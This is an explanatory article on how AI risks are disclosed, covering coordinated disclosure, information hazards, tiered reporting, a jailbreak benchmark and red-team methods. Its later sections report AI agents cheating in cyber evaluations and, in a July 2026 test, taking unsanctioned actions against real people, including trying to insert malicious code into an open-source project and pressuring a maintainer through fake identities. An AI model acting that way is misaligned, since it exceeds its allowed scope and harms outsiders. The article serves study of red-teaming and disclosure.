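# How AI risks are disclosed: leaks, third-party audits, structured red-teaming and controlled publication

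## Who knows about an AI system's dangers, and how the public comes to know

AI risk disclosure means sharing information about an AI system's dangers with people who do not have it, such as users, other companies, regulators and the press. The information may concern what the system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Developers disclose some of it by choice and some because the law requires it. Outside researchers, employees and journalists also publish some without the developer's permission.

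Most knowledge of an AI system's dangers starts inside the company that develops it. The developer tests a model before anyone outside has used it, and can watch how customers use it after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, compares this position with that of energy companies that understood their products' effect on the climate better than policymakers did and did not fully share what they knew. The report also draws on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores 14 large developers on how much they make public. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for efforts to reduce them, and 15% for what happens once people use the models. These scores predate every state law described below, so they provide a baseline but don't measure current practice.

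The risk falls largely on people outside the companies that build AI systems. A driver can lower her own risk by wearing a seat belt, but as Bommasani and colleagues point out, nobody can opt out of AI's society-wide effects once its use is widespread. For example, an attacker could use a chatbot to target a water utility that serves people who have never used one.

Some of the evidence about an AI system's dangers would help attackers if it were published. A precise account of how a tester bypassed a model's safeguards is the most convincing proof that they are weak, but it also shows others how to bypass them. A company can cite that danger, or its trade secrets, to withhold a finding that is merely embarrassing, and outsiders who cannot see the finding cannot easily tell the real reason.

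### Capabilities, findings and the people who test

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could contribute to severe harm, such as finding exploitable software flaws or helping make a biological weapon. In one prominent case, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described its Mythos model as too powerful a cyberweapon for public release. A sponsor of Illinois' AI safety law alluded to that case when arguing for the law, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

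A finding is evidence about a system's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that someone could disclose, such as a test score, a transcript or an engineer's note that a filter failed. A capability exists whether or not anyone has looked for it, but findings depend on who looked, for how long and with what access. Two honest testers can therefore report different things about the same model, and a test may find nothing only because it was short.

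*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes flaws from incidents. A flaw is a set of conditions or behaviours that lets a system violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. An incident is a real event that has caused harm, loss or a policy violation, so a popular product can have a flaw for a year without an incident.

Testers differ in how independent they are of the developer. Suppose testers want to know whether a new model can find exploitable flaws in commercial software. In first-party testing, the developer's own security staff run the test. In second-party testing, a security firm runs it under contract to the developer. In third-party testing, a university group with no contract runs it using the same access any customer can buy.

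The university group has the most freedom in what it reports but usually the least access to the model. It may never see the model before release, or the version without safeguards. It also runs a legal risk. Bommasani and colleagues note that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so a tester can lose an account for demonstrating a weakness. Outsiders still have advantages that a developer cannot get by hiring, because there are thousands of them, they come from places and professions not represented on its staff, and they have no commercial tie to protect.

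The term "third-party" is used in conflicting ways. A third-party audit is an examination of a developer's systems, practices or claims by an independent organisation with access to non-public information. The auditor normally has a contract with the developer, which may pay for the audit. Longpre and colleagues class a tester with a contract as second-party, but under Illinois law an auditor retained by the developer counts as an independent third party. Because the label is a poor guide to independence, readers need to know who paid for the audit, who set its scope and who could stop its publication.

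### The routes, and who decides

Most of what the public learns about developers' practices is what the developers choose to disclose, mainly in their own reports. These are often system cards, which developers publish with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. The developer decides what to include, subject to any minimum the law sets.

Staged release is also a form of disclosure, but of a model rather than a document. The developer gives the model to selected users first and then to more people, so that some can learn what it can do and prepare before everyone has it. The developer decides who gets access at each stage and when the next stage begins.

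Structured red-teaming is adversarial testing with a fixed scope, rules, and procedures for recording and reporting findings. Whoever commissioned the test, who may not be the developer, usually decides whether to publish the findings. At the DEF CON 32 hacker conference, the Generative Red Team 2 event gave participants a description of each model's intended use and a platform for their reports, and an independent panel ruled on disputes over their findings.

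When a third party audits an AI system, the contract or the law that requires the audit determines whether the findings can be published. Some contracts give the developer a publication veto, the right to stop the auditor from publishing. Auditors who sign such a contract may be unable to tell the public any of what they learned.

A flaw report goes from an outsider to the developer or to another body that can act on it. The two sides usually negotiate when to tell the public, but both know that the finder can publish alone if the talks fail. An incident notice goes to a regulator, or to the people affected, after something has gone wrong. The law may specify which incidents require a notice and set the deadline, and the authority that receives the notice may then control how much of it is disclosed to others.

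In the remaining routes, the company does not decide what is disclosed. A leak is the release of non-public information without the holder's permission. Someone may choose to leak the information, or it may get out by accident, for example through a misconfigured web page. In employee disclosure, an employee chooses to take a concern to a manager, a regulator or a journalist, and often suffers some personal harm as a result. Only some of these reports count as protected disclosures, for which the law forbids retaliation.

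One finding can take several routes in turn, with a different party deciding how to handle it at each stage. For example, a contracted tester might discover a weakness, and the developer might give it two mild sentences in the system card. An employee who has read the full test report might then find those sentences misleading and write to a regulator.

### What AI inherits from computer security

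People who work on software security argued over most of this decades earlier, and AI researchers have borrowed their vocabulary. In the early years of computer networks, anyone who found a vulnerability, a weakness in software that an attacker could exploit, told the vendor quietly and waited. CERT, a coordination centre now at Carnegie Mellon University, began work in 1988 and became the clearing house for these reports. According to an essay in the archives of the Information Security News mailing list, it verified each report, alerted the vendors, and published the details once a fix was available. Vendors therefore controlled when the details were published, and they had little reason to hurry to fix a weakness that no customer knew about.

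In November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list whose policy was to publish vulnerabilities whether or not the vendor had responded. The practice of publishing all the details to everyone as early as possible became known as full disclosure. In *Boston Court's Meddling With "Full Disclosure" Is Unwelcome*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2008) recalled that researchers had also tried announcing that a vulnerability existed while withholding the details, but vendors denied the problem or called it theoretical. By his account, vendors began to fix vulnerabilities quickly and consistently only after full disclosure had become the norm.

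*Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007) argues against secrecy on the grounds that it relies on two assumptions, that attackers cannot find the weakness themselves and that companies will spend money fixing a weakness nobody knows about. Vendors replied, also correctly, that customers can do little with the details until a patch exists, while an unskilled attacker can do a lot with them immediately.

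The compromise was coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. Many company policies still use an older name, "responsible disclosure". CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* rejects that name as too vague, because it turns attention to who is good or bad and away from the problem. Schneier insisted that the practice still depends on the threat of publication, since a vendor who knew that the finder would wait forever could delay the fix forever. Research from 2010, cited by Longpre and colleagues, gives this some support, finding that disclosure greatly sped up vendors' release of patches. Governments have since written the practice into rules. US civilian agencies must have vulnerability disclosure policies, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to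 adopt coordinated disclosure.

The rule of publishing a software flaw once it is fixed depends on having a patch. After the vendor corrects the code and customers install the new version, the published details lose most of their value to an attacker. A machine-learning model often has no clear point at which a flaw is fixed. Its answers vary from one attempt to the next, and as Longpre and colleagues put it, models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. The developer can train the model to refuse a kind of request or add a filter in front of it, which makes the harmful answer rarer, but a differently worded request may still get through. This makes it hard to decide when to publish.

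Evidence is also harder to preserve. Most consumer models run on the developer's servers, where users cannot see which version they are using, so someone who finds a flaw may be unable to reproduce it after the developer changes the system. Open-weight models have the opposite problem, because their developers have published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and cannot recall downloaded copies.

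Dangerous capabilities fit the comparison with software vulnerabilities even less well, because they may not be defects at all. A bank's defenders want to buy the same skill that an attacker would use to find a hole in its software. And if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, no vendor could patch people's vulnerability to that weapon. A detailed account of the model's help would be about as useful to an attacker after a 90-day disclosure period as on the first day. For such findings, how much detail to release and to whom matters more than when to release it.

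Someone who finds a flaw in an AI model must also decide whom to tell. Researchers have shown that a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, can often work on models from several developers. Bommasani and colleagues add that a flaw in one model may concern the suppliers of its training data and the firms that build applications on it. Yet when Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems, they saw little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors. The finder has to notify each company separately, or tell one and leave the rest exposed. Longpre and colleagues judge AI flaw reporting to be decades behind software flaw reporting. They were introducing a reporting system of their own, which gives them an interest in finding the current ones inadequate, but their assessment probably matches the experience of people who have reported one flaw to several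 companies.

### The laws that now force some disclosure

Five instruments come up repeatedly in what follows, three of them from US states and all of them recent.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers; Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

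New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, sets similar duties. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois' SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits. According to National Law Review's *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections start on January 1, 2028. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* gives the same schedule.

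The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has since postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

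The state laws apply to few companies. Illinois places the heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. But these companies make the models that most people use. Lawmakers told WTOP News that, by one estimate, the three states account for roughly 40% of the US AI market.

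*Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, lists all three state laws as enacted, but their future is uncertain. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. As of June 2026, the White House had given no sign that it had sued a state over one, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, an Associated Press story published by Fox 32 Chicago.

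Congress could do more than the order has. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that a June House draft would freeze state laws on how companies develop AI for three years and impose federal safety plans and audits. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws. Both were still drafts when reported, so anyone relying on a state deadline or protection should first check whether either has passed.

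## Deciding what to disclose, to whom and in how much detail

The laws described above apply to only a few large developers. Everyone else who has a finding must decide what to release, to whom and in how much detail, and so must those developers where the law leaves them a choice.

Suppose a university team finds that a company's chatbot, which normally refuses dangerous questions about viruses, answers some of them when the user words them in a certain way. The team first has to work out whether the answers could help anyone make a weapon. The failed refusals prove that a safeguard is weak, but the answers may be wrong or may repeat a textbook, and only a specialist who reads them can tell.

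Next, the team considers who could use the information to reduce the danger. The company can adjust its filter, and other developers can check their own models for the same weakness. A hospital may want to know that the risk exists, but it has no use for the exact wording.

The team then considers misuse. An experienced virologist would learn little from the chatbot, and someone with no training probably couldn't act on its answers. The concern is people who could use the answers but couldn't work them out alone. The marginal risk of a disclosure is the harm it adds beyond what these people could already do with existing information and tools. If attackers have traded the same wording on a forum for months, the team's paper adds less risk.

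Different audiences need different details about a failed safeguard. The company that developed the model needs the exact prompts to reproduce the failure. Other developers may need only a description of the weakness. The public needs to know that the safeguard failed, roughly how often, and whether the company has fixed it. A team that chooses a journal before working out these needs will tend to publish whatever the journal expects.

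### How true information can cause harm

*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper lists more than thirty types, three of which come up often in AI disclosure.

A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable reader can develop without the data. Sometimes the reader only needs to learn that something is possible, as with the first nuclear bomb. An attention hazard comes from pointing to information that is already public. An adversary has to search through many possible ways to do harm to find an effective one, and a report that ranks a society's worst weaknesses shortens the search.

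The exact wording of the university team's prompts is a data hazard, which the team can remove by deleting the prompts. The general description of what defeats the filter may still be an idea hazard. A headline that calls the chatbot the easiest to misuse adds an attention hazard, even if everything in the article was already known.

Hiding information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

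Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it, because the benefits of the information may far outweigh the harm. He catalogued the ways information can do harm without estimating how common or serious they are. A developer that withholds a test result as an "infohazard" has therefore identified a possible harm, but it still has to show that the harm outweighs the benefit of disclosure.

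### Why publication may help defenders less in AI

Publishing a finding can help both attackers and defenders, so the effect on security depends on who gains more. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that defenders usually gain less from published AI research than from published software vulnerabilities.

In February 2019 OpenAI declined to immediately release the largest version of GPT-2, a text-generating model, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics, borrowing arguments from computer security, said that attackers could easily build such a model themselves and that defenders needed one to study. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that holding it back was futile.

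Shevlane and Dafoe accepted that such arguments often work for software, but asked whether they also apply to AI research. They considered whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway ("counterfactual possession") and whether attackers could apply it. Publication helps attackers most in what they call a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, where people can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Where that zone lies depends on what the researcher publishes. A new scientific insight helps skilled people who were close to finding it. Working code helps less skilled people, and trained weights help those who cannot afford to train a model.

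Publication helps defenders only if they lacked the knowledge, a good defence exists, and they can distribute it easily. Software tends to meet the last two conditions, because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks and customers' computers install it automatically. Physical locks are less likely to meet them. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. He said there was no simple and completely effective remedy short of replacing the master-key system, which owners would have had to do building by building.

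Shevlane and Dafoe think much AI misuse resembles the lock problem. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. The fraud worked because people recognise one another by voice, and no patch can change that. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but using it could mean monitoring ordinary calls and wrongly flagging some of them. Detection can also fail. The University of Washington team behind Grover, a model built to generate fake news for research, found that after a detector had filtered the model's articles, those that remained were harder to detect.

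They tentatively concluded that publication would make security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They left out the other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and the ability to hold laboratories to account, so a researcher could accept their argument and still decide to publish.

The argument is weaker where the developer can fix the problem. Shevlane and Dafoe were mainly concerned with research that attackers could use against society, whereas the university team has found a weakness in one company's product. If the chatbot runs on the company's servers, the company can retrain the model or block the requests for every user at once. Shevlane and Dafoe's own criteria favour disclosure when such a central fix is possible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that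 companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, and that the problem is the lack of a safe and reliable way to tell them.

That supports telling the company, but it is a weaker reason to tell everyone. The company can start fixing the flaw as soon as it has the prompts, and publication mainly adds pressure if it delays. Even after a fix, an attacker can switch to a competitor's model, or to an open-weight model that nobody can update centrally. If the finding concerns a dangerous capability, blocking it in one product leaves it available in other models that have it. Shevlane and Dafoe's argument is therefore strongest for capabilities and open-weight models, and weakest for a safeguard flaw in a single hosted product.

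Shevlane and Dafoe also object to two marginal-risk arguments that researchers often use to justify publication, that another group will soon publish the same thing or that their paper adds only a little to existing work. They want researchers to ask instead what decision the whole field should make. This is useful because a hundred papers that each add a little could together give an attacker a great deal. But it goes too far if it means ignoring what attackers can plainly already do. A reasonable compromise is to treat a detail as public only when attackers can already find it in a form they can use.

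### A worked example with three levels of detail

The university team could publish only its conclusion, add its method and aggregate scores, or also release the full prompts and transcripts. The numbers below are invented. They express the expected defensive benefit and the expected harm from misuse on the same scale, so the team can subtract the harm from the benefit.

| What the team publishes | Defensive benefit | Misuse cost | Net benefit |
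|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion only | 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Method and aggregate scores | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Full prompts and transcripts | 7 | 9 | −2 |

The best of the three levels of disclosure is the middle one, which includes the method and scores but not the prompts. Publishing only the conclusion warns people but gives other researchers no way to judge it. Adding the method and scores lets them judge it, and raises the benefit by 4 and the harm by 0.8. Adding the prompts as well raises the benefit by only 1 more and the harm by another 8.

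The team can reach this answer without precise numbers. Full release would be better than the middle level only if the harm from its misuse were below 2, so the estimate of 9 could be more than four times too high without changing the choice.

If no defender can act yet, perhaps because the weakness is in an open-weight model and nobody knows how to counter it, the benefits might fall to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7 while the harms stay the same. The net benefits would then be 0.3, −0.3 and −8.3, so the team should publish only the conclusion, which may still lead a government or a funder to start work on a defence. If the benefit of publishing the conclusion were below 0.2, the team should publish nothing for now and tell only the people who might develop a defence.

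The case for disclosure is stronger if attackers already have the prompts but most defenders have not seen them. The benefits stay at 2, 6 and 7, while the harms might fall to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Some harm remains because the paper would still draw attention to the prompts. The net benefits are then 1.9, 5.8 and 6.5, so full release is best. If defenders have the prompts too, the benefits also shrink, and the team may have little to add beyond confirming that the prompts work.

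These calculations all assume that everyone receives the same version. If the team publishes its method and scores but gives the prompts only to the company, it can gain most of the extra benefit of full release with a small part of the risk.

### Reporting tiers

A reporting tier is a level of disclosure that specifies who receives information and what they receive. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes support for sharing general insights widely and sharing detailed scenarios only with trusted technical bodies. Participants suggested that a risk model's structure, meaning how it connects causes to harms, is often more useful to others than its exact values, which may be more sensitive and apply only to one setting.

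In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, published an *Issue Brief* that sets out tiers for biological safety evaluations. These test whether a model's knowledge of biology could contribute to large-scale harm.

| Tier | Who receives it | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The research question, the scientific domain, methods in outline, participants' expertise, models tested, example tasks, how the evaluators analysed the results, main findings and limitations |
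| Trusted networks | Trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors, relevant government agencies | Full threat models (accounts of who might cause harm and how), in-depth methods, detailed interpretation of results, an outline of how testers enhanced the model |
| Private | Those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer and, when appropriate, government agencies | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data, private test datasets |

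One test can supply material for all three tiers. If the developer tests a model on private virology exam questions, the public report would include the score and one example question with the virus's name removed. Trusted researchers would see more detail about how the test worked. The full set of questions would go only to those who need it for a decision, such as another evaluator or a national security body.

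The brief includes government agencies in both restricted tiers but does not entitle them to everything in either. Developers' own policies can be just as loose about what governments receive. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one developer's policy on informing governments when a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. The developer says only that it "aims" to share relevant information, and it chooses what to include. The framework does not commit the developer to publishing evaluation reports on its deployed models.

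The brief allows the tier to change with the result. If a test suggests that a model lacks a dangerous capability, some experts want evaluators to publish more of the evidence, because outsiders need to check the claim and the evidence is less likely to help an attacker. If a model crosses a danger threshold, the evaluators may publish little more than an overall risk level. That is sensible for security, but it means the public gets less evidence for alarming results than for reassuring ones.

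Many of the experts the Forum consulted, though not all, wanted developers to publish how they had enhanced a model before testing it, because weak enhancement can make a capable model look harmless. The brief puts only an outline of this work in the middle tier, but suggests that developers could tell the public how many hours they spent on it.

The brief also gives conflicting advice on whether evaluators should name a publicly available model in which they find a dangerous weakness. It tells them to name the model they tested if it is already public, so that outside experts can help fix problems, but it also tells them not to name a model with an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. The safer course is usually to tell the developer first and name the model after a fix. The brief allows wider sharing at that point, or after a preset period such as 12 months.

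Vetted outsiders may need some restricted material to reach a correct conclusion. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) gives the example of a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. An evaluator who can read it can better tell whether the model cannot answer a dangerous question or has instructions to refuse. The same information would help someone trying to get around the refusal.

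### How MLCommons restricts its jailbreak results

MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, faced a similar choice about results comparing several models. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models 264 hazardous prompts, first as written and then altered with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% with the original prompts to 18.65% with the altered ones.

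The benchmark report gives each model's overall grade and how much its safety fell under attack. It also gives results for each kind of hazard and each broad type of attack, but only for all models combined. MLCommons withholds the particular attacks, the altered prompts and the code. Readers can see that a model held up badly, but not which model is weakest on questions about weapons or which attack to use on it. Secrecy also protects the test, because a developer that had the prompts could train its model to pass without making it safer in general.

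MLCommons treated every publication decision as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm, whereas the worked example above used the expected harm. For each hazard, it considered how severe, widespread and reversible the harm could be, and whether the content had a lawful use. It also considered whether likely attackers mainly lacked information or materials, and how sophisticated they were.

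These considerations led MLCommons to different plans for different grave hazards. For indiscriminate weapons, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than combined results for all the models. For child sexual exploitation, it expects to publish results for each model in future, because child-safety experts advised that organisations responding to such abuse could use them.

MLCommons has so far withheld each model's results by hazard, for all 11 hazards, because the measurements are too rough. At a member organisation's suggestion, it adopted a rule that results this sensitive need margins of error. It had only 24 prompts for each hazard, and its automated judge made more errors than its target allowed. Apart from any risk of helping attackers, this imprecision is a good reason to withhold the results, because a wrong figure could steer child-safety workers away from the model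 that most needs their attention.

Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine the full records under controlled conditions. Maple and colleagues describe one such review, which covered only how MLCommons had implemented the attacks. A member organisation carried it out, which gives outsiders less assurance than a review by someone with no stake in the benchmark.

### Secrecy that hides embarrassment, and openness that nobody can undo

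The term "information hazard" is broad enough to be abused. Bostrom's catalogue includes the embarrassment hazard, in which people or firms suffer because others learn something discreditable about them. A developer could therefore correctly call a failed safety test an information hazard even if the only danger was to its reputation. Bostrom warned that policies to restrict information have often served special interests and that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical of such policies.

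Current practice gives sceptics some support. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that the most consequential safety claims are often the hardest to check. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 with a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK AI Security Institute also evaluated the model. However, key sections of the risk assessment were redacted, and outsiders could not reproduce the results behind the safety claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider this the most cooperative current disclosure, so other releases presumably give outsiders less information.

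One proposal for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, would limit what developers can claim when they withhold evidence. Researchers who publish their evidence could make ordinary scientific claims. Researchers who show it only to a confidential panel could make strong but qualified claims. Those who show it to nobody could still mention the result, but could not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or safe to release. Reviewers could challenge which of these three levels applies. The rules would remove much of the advantage of needless secrecy without forcing anyone to publish dangerous material. Their reach would be small at first, since the panel would begin with at most five papers a year. A company could also avoid them by publishing on its own website.

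Outsiders can also take part in the decision to withhold information. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a committee that includes a safety reviewer unconnected with the study, a right of appeal, and public notice of any restriction and the reason for it. Bostrom's point that secrets attract attention counts against public notice. An adversary learns little from a notice about a familiar danger such as biological weapons, but for a new kind of attack, even the reason for the restriction could reveal the idea. The outside reviewer then becomes the main check on the decision.

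Disclosing only that a review took place can also reassure people more than it should. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an option in which evaluators disclose that they reviewed a developer, along with the review's purpose and dates, but publish no findings. The developer could then cite the review even if the evaluators had found a serious problem.

The case for caution is that nobody can take back published information. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues add in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that a developer can always release later what it withholds today, so it has some reason to wait when it is very uncertain. They suggest that developers date-stamp withheld findings and store them in private repositories. A dated record would make it harder for a company to deny later that it knew of a danger.

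But waiting can also do irreversible harm. A water utility cannot recover the months it could have spent preparing for an attack, and safety researchers cannot correct a finding they never see. A decision to withhold should therefore have a review date. It should also cover as little as possible, because publishing a conclusion usually helps attackers far less than publishing the prompts behind it.

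Pressure for openness can even make people less willing to write things down. Bostrom cites a study which found that members of the US Federal Reserve's monetary policy committee voiced less dissent after it began publishing detailed transcripts of their meetings. AI developers have similar reasons to stay silent. Participants in the risk-modelling workshop asked what would protect a developer, evaluator or government body from legal or reputational harm if it disclosed a danger before anyone had a remedy. Without such protection, they warned, the people who know most about a danger may have strong reasons to suppress it.

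## Running red-team tests whose results can be published

Testers can avoid some of that pressure by agreeing what they will publish before anyone knows the results. Structured red-teaming suits this because testers set the scope and rules in advance and keep full records. Those early choices also determine what readers can conclude from the published numbers.

### Setting up the test

The threat has to be specific enough to test. A team can test whether someone with ordinary IT skills could use a model to take over a small company's network within a week, because that question specifies an attacker, a target, a harm and a time limit. The question of whether a model "can be misused" is too vague to test.

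The team then needs people who can act like that attacker and people who can judge what the model produces. Developers often rely too heavily on their own technical staff. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) cites research that found that most employee testers know little about languages, law or history, and that most testing is in English. Testing only in English reveals little about how a company's filters handle other languages, such as Hindi.

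Next, the testers record which version of the model they are testing and which safeguards are on. They turn the safeguards off to measure what the model can do, and on to measure how well the safeguards work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading developers' models, does both. In its cyber tests, it has switched off the developers' classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous activity, so those results don't describe what a member of the public could do with the product.

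AISI's safeguard tests measure how long its testers take to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that this time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. Every system AISI tested could still be bypassed somehow, so reporting only whether testers succeeded would have hidden the improvement.

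Rules of engagement specify what the testers may attack, what they may do to it and when they must stop. Human testers need written permission, since without it their tests may break the law or the developer's terms of service. An AI agent, a model that uses tools and works through many steps by itself, needs the rules in its instructions and technical limits that still hold if it ignores the rules.

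The testers should log every attempt, including those that failed or broke the rules, because nobody can calculate a success rate without the failures. Someone also has to read the logs, because an apparent success may be the result of cheating. AISI said in July 2026 that every model it tested had sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations, meaning it took a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach its goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives a rate of 12.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

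The team should write its severity scale before it sees any results, or the developer may later argue that the findings were minor. For a biology test, the lowest grade might cover answers that repeat a textbook, and the highest might cover answers that let a novice do something dangerous they could not do before. Two people should grade each serious finding separately, and the report should include how often they disagreed.

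The last step before testing is to agree on who will publish the results and by what date, which figures will appear whatever the outcome, and what kinds of detail the developer may ask to remove. A developer that does not yet know the results has less reason to bargain over these terms. Lee warned in *No Safety Without Standards* (March 2024) that companies could decide for themselves how much to reveal about their red-teaming. More than two years later, evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) said there was still no standard for what their reports include or leave out.

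### Contracted experts, open competitions and government institutes

Contracted experts can test an unreleased model on dangerous subjects, but the developer controls how much time they get. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates models' biology capabilities, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. According to NPR, OpenAI agreed to five business days. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four.

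SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluation conditions. The standard says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, so readers can see that the testers had a fifth of that time. The head of policy at Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

Specialist firms can also build tests that are harder to prepare for. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test on real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the easy, medium and hard challenges, but most of the medium and hard ones remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top tier. Astra also found and exploited several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some in widely used software. The unsolved challenges matter for publication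 because they allow the test to show whether the next model is more capable.

Open competitions offer many more testers. The 2023 event at DEF CON was the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then, but more recent numbers are far larger. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models, which produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. Raconteur credits the attempts to the institute, but they probably come from a public competition it supported in 2025.

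About 3.4% of those attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least some of the time. This is not a typical attacker's success rate, because competitors can concentrate on whatever looks easiest and reuse an approach that works. The models were anonymous, so the public could learn that all of them had failed but not which was weakest. Competitions are a cheap way to find many different failures, but they are poorly suited to testing whether a model can help with biological weapons, because the organisers would have to give strangers a model with its safeguards off.

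A government institute can draw on secret information about real attackers, and it has no product to sell. AISI's newest published exercise, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI built it with a US security company, SpecterOps, and chose not to plant a route for an attacker. The task was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

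Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

AISI published facts that weaken the test's headline result. A set-up error had given the models more access to internal systems than the researchers intended. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and some standard Windows protections were not running. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

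A report should also state its time limit, because a shorter limit can make a model look much less capable. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped every run after 40 hours, it would have recorded more than half of the successes as failures.

### When the test itself reaches real people

AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off. It had allowed internet access in a July 2026 test, with unexpected consequences. AISI's *Incident Report* describes that test, which compared two simulated networks by running seven models on them, for 122 runs in total. AISI left the internet on so that the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

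In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a volunteer maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it said some actions had a limited effect outside the test.

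AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, so they had not broken out of their test environment. OpenAI says the task instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but that they did not specify how the agents were allowed to use the internet. Some instructions also contained an error that made the task appear impossible unless the agents went out of scope. AISI does not think this fully explains what happened, because some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

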